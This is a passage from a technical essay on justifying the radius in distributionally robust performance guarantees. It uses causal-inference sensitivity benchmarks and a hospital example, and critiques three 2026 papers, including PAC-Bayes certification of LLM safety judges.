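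### Benchmarks from causal inference

Researchers who estimate causal effects from observational data have a similar problem. Confounders, variables that affect both the treatment and the outcome, can bias the estimate, and researchers cannot measure the ones missing from their data. In *Making sense of sensitivity*, Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) ask how strong a missing confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. Their robustness value is the share of the remaining variation, in both treatment and outcome, that such a confounder would have to explain to bring the estimate to zero.

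Suppose an estimate is four standard errors from zero in a regression with about 1,000 observations, so its robustness value is about 12%. Like a radius, this number is hard to judge alone, so Cinelli and Hazlett compare the missing confounder with variables in the data. If age explains 3% of the remaining variation in treatment and 4% of that in the outcome, a confounder as strong as age would reduce the estimate by about 30%, and only one more than three times as strong would bring it to zero. Someone who knows the subject can discuss whether such a variable might exist. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) gives a published example where the estimated effect survives a confounder twice as strong as being female.

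One can benchmark a radius in the same way, by comparing it with past shifts instead of observed variables. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) takes a similar approach by comparing unobserved confounding after a treatment with the confounding visible in earlier periods.

Suppose a hospital's model has an error rate of 9% on emergency patients and 4% on the rest. Emergencies made up 20% of the training data, so the overall error rate was 5%. The hospital has records of three changes in the proportion of emergency patients. The table assumes that the error rate within each group stayed the same.

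| Known shift | Emergency share | Chi-square divergence | Error after the shift | Worst-case error at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 24% | 0.01 | 5.2% | 7.2% |
| Last winter | 32% | 0.09 | 5.6% | 11.5% |
| Merger with another hospital | 50% | 0.56 | 6.5% | 21.3% |

A radius of 0.1 is slightly more than last winter's divergence. The worst-case error passes 20% at a radius of 0.47, about five times last winter's divergence. Since chi-square divergence grows with the square of the change, the mix would have to move only 2.3 times as far as it did last winter to reach that radius. The table also shows that the worst case is pessimistic, since none of the known shifts raised the error by more than 1.5 points.

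These divergences measure only the change in the share of emergencies. If the patients also became older, the full shift was larger, and a divergence computed over finer categories would capture more of it. The hospital should measure past shifts over the same variables whose distribution the ball allows to change.

The benchmark should also not come from the losses it is meant to put in context. For example, the figure of 0.10 for the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set was calculated from the observed fall in coverage. For the same prediction sets, the worst-case miss rate at that radius must therefore equal the observed rate of 12%.

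Comparisons of strength also depend on the measure. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) points out that there are many ways to define the relative importance of observed and unobserved variables, and each gives a different robustness check. Distances between distributions have the same problem. Last winter's shift was nine times as large as an ordinary month's in chi-square divergence, but only three times as large in total variation.

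Benchmark results can't prove that the next shift will resemble the known ones. But in deployment, unlike in causal inference, the hospital can measure the next shift after it happens and check whether the radius was large enough.

### Three guarantees from 2026

Three recent papers offer guarantees for learned models, and their radii have very different support.

Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, want a bound whose every term someone can check. For a shift in the inputs of Wasserstein size at most ρ, they give

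loss in deployment ≤ loss in training + ρ × (slope of the loss) × (slope of the model).

The radius ρ can be either prescribed or an upper confidence bound computed from data. The inequality could serve as a certificate if the confidence bound is valid, whereas a prescribed radius gives one point on a sensitivity curve.

In their worked example, Gokavarapu and colleagues estimate the radius by comparing the training inputs with an unlabelled sample from deployment. If there is a single input variable ranging from 0 to 1, the samples are 0.05 apart, and the two slopes multiply to 2, the bound on the loss rises by 0.10. They say that this covers only the two samples, and they leave open how to extend it to the two populations. With 1,000 points in each sample, a standard inequality for distribution functions would add about 0.09 to the radius at 95% confidence, nearly tripling it.

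The theorem also has an error that no radius can fix. It assumes that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, but the proof compares the losses at two inputs as if both had the same distribution of labels. Suppose every patient over 50 is sick, every younger patient is healthy, and a model calls everyone healthy. If 1% of the training patients are over 50, the training error is 1%. The model's slope is zero because its answer never changes, so the bound stays at 1% for every ρ. In a clinic where all patients are over 50, the error is 100%. The bound holds if each case keeps its label while its recorded inputs change, as when a clinic replaces a measuring device.

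Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, study in-context learning, where a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. They analyse a simplified model that learns linear regression tasks with d inputs from N examples, and put a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around the distribution of tasks. If m is the size of each attention head, a measure of the model's capacity, their bound is

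worst-case loss ≤ ordinary loss + C₁ρ√(d/m) + ρ²/(2√N) + a term of order 1/N.

They conclude that the radius a model can safely tolerate grows at least like √m, so quadrupling the capacity m at least doubles the radius. Their synthetic tests roughly agree. But the bound supports this growth rate only while the ρ² term is small. With 100 examples and a tolerated extra loss of 0.1, that term alone reaches 0.1 at a radius of 1.4, however large m is.

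Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 real language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They defined the "safe radius" as the largest share of examples with flipped labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. They acknowledge that flipping labels does not correspond exactly to their Wasserstein ball, and call the experiment a qualitative stress test. In one family, the safe radius rose from 0.44 for the smallest model to 0.59 for one six times as large, but with a different number of examples the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 3-billion one. Some of these values exceed 0.5, the largest share they describe testing. Above that share, most of the examples are wrong, so a model that still answers correctly is probably relying on what it learned before seeing them.

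This work is a sensitivity analysis, so it can compare models. It does not establish that larger models are safer in use, because it contains no evidence about how far real tasks lie from the centre of the ball. That distance could also grow with the safe radius, since users adapt to what a model can do.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) certify judges, models that decide whether another model's replies are safe, in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. A PAC-Bayes bound is the judge's observed error plus an allowance that grows with the complexity of what the judge learned and shrinks with the amount of data. They keep the allowance small by fine-tuning so few parameters that the whole change can fit into 80 bits. By their formula, a judge with an 80-bit change and an observed error of 10% has a certified error of about 27% with 792 examples and 10.7% with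 300,000.

All of that allowance is for sampling error. The guarantee holds only while the monitored model, its sampling settings, its system prompt and the distribution of prompts stay the same. Lamb and colleagues say so, and require a new calculation on fresh labelled data if any of these change. In DRO terms, they certify only the distribution behind the data, which amounts to an ambiguity set of radius zero. The claim is well supported, but a company that edits its system prompt every week would have to repeat the calculation with new labelled data each time.

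A user could extend such a certificate with a curve that bounds the error at each shift size. If the certified error is 20%, the formula for a classifier shows that the error is at most 24% for a chi-square shift of 0.01 and 33% for a shift of 0.1. The user would still have to find out how large a shift a new system prompt causes.

### What to report

Readers can judge a robustness result with a hand-picked radius if its author states four things:

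- The distance, with its scaling conventions (such as any factor of ½ in chi-square), and which variables may change.
- The radius and how the author chose it, including whether anyone looked at the shifted test data first.
- The curve of worst-case loss against radius, starting from the ordinary loss at radius zero and continuing well past the chosen value.
- Known shifts on the same scale, with the loss that each one actually caused.

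The hospital could write that its model had a 5% error in testing and that it chose a chi-square radius of 0.1, defined with (t − 1)², because this slightly exceeds last winter's change in the share of emergencies. It would report a worst-case error of 11.9% at that radius, plot the worst-case error for radii up to 1, and add that the actual error last winter was 5.6%. A reader who expects a merger could then look up the worst-case error at a radius of 0.56 instead.

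For a chatbot, the known shifts could be differences between months, user groups and regions, like those measured in the WildChat study. If an author cannot place any known shift on the scale, the result can still be useful as a sensitivity curve or a better-trained model, but the author should not present it as a certificate.
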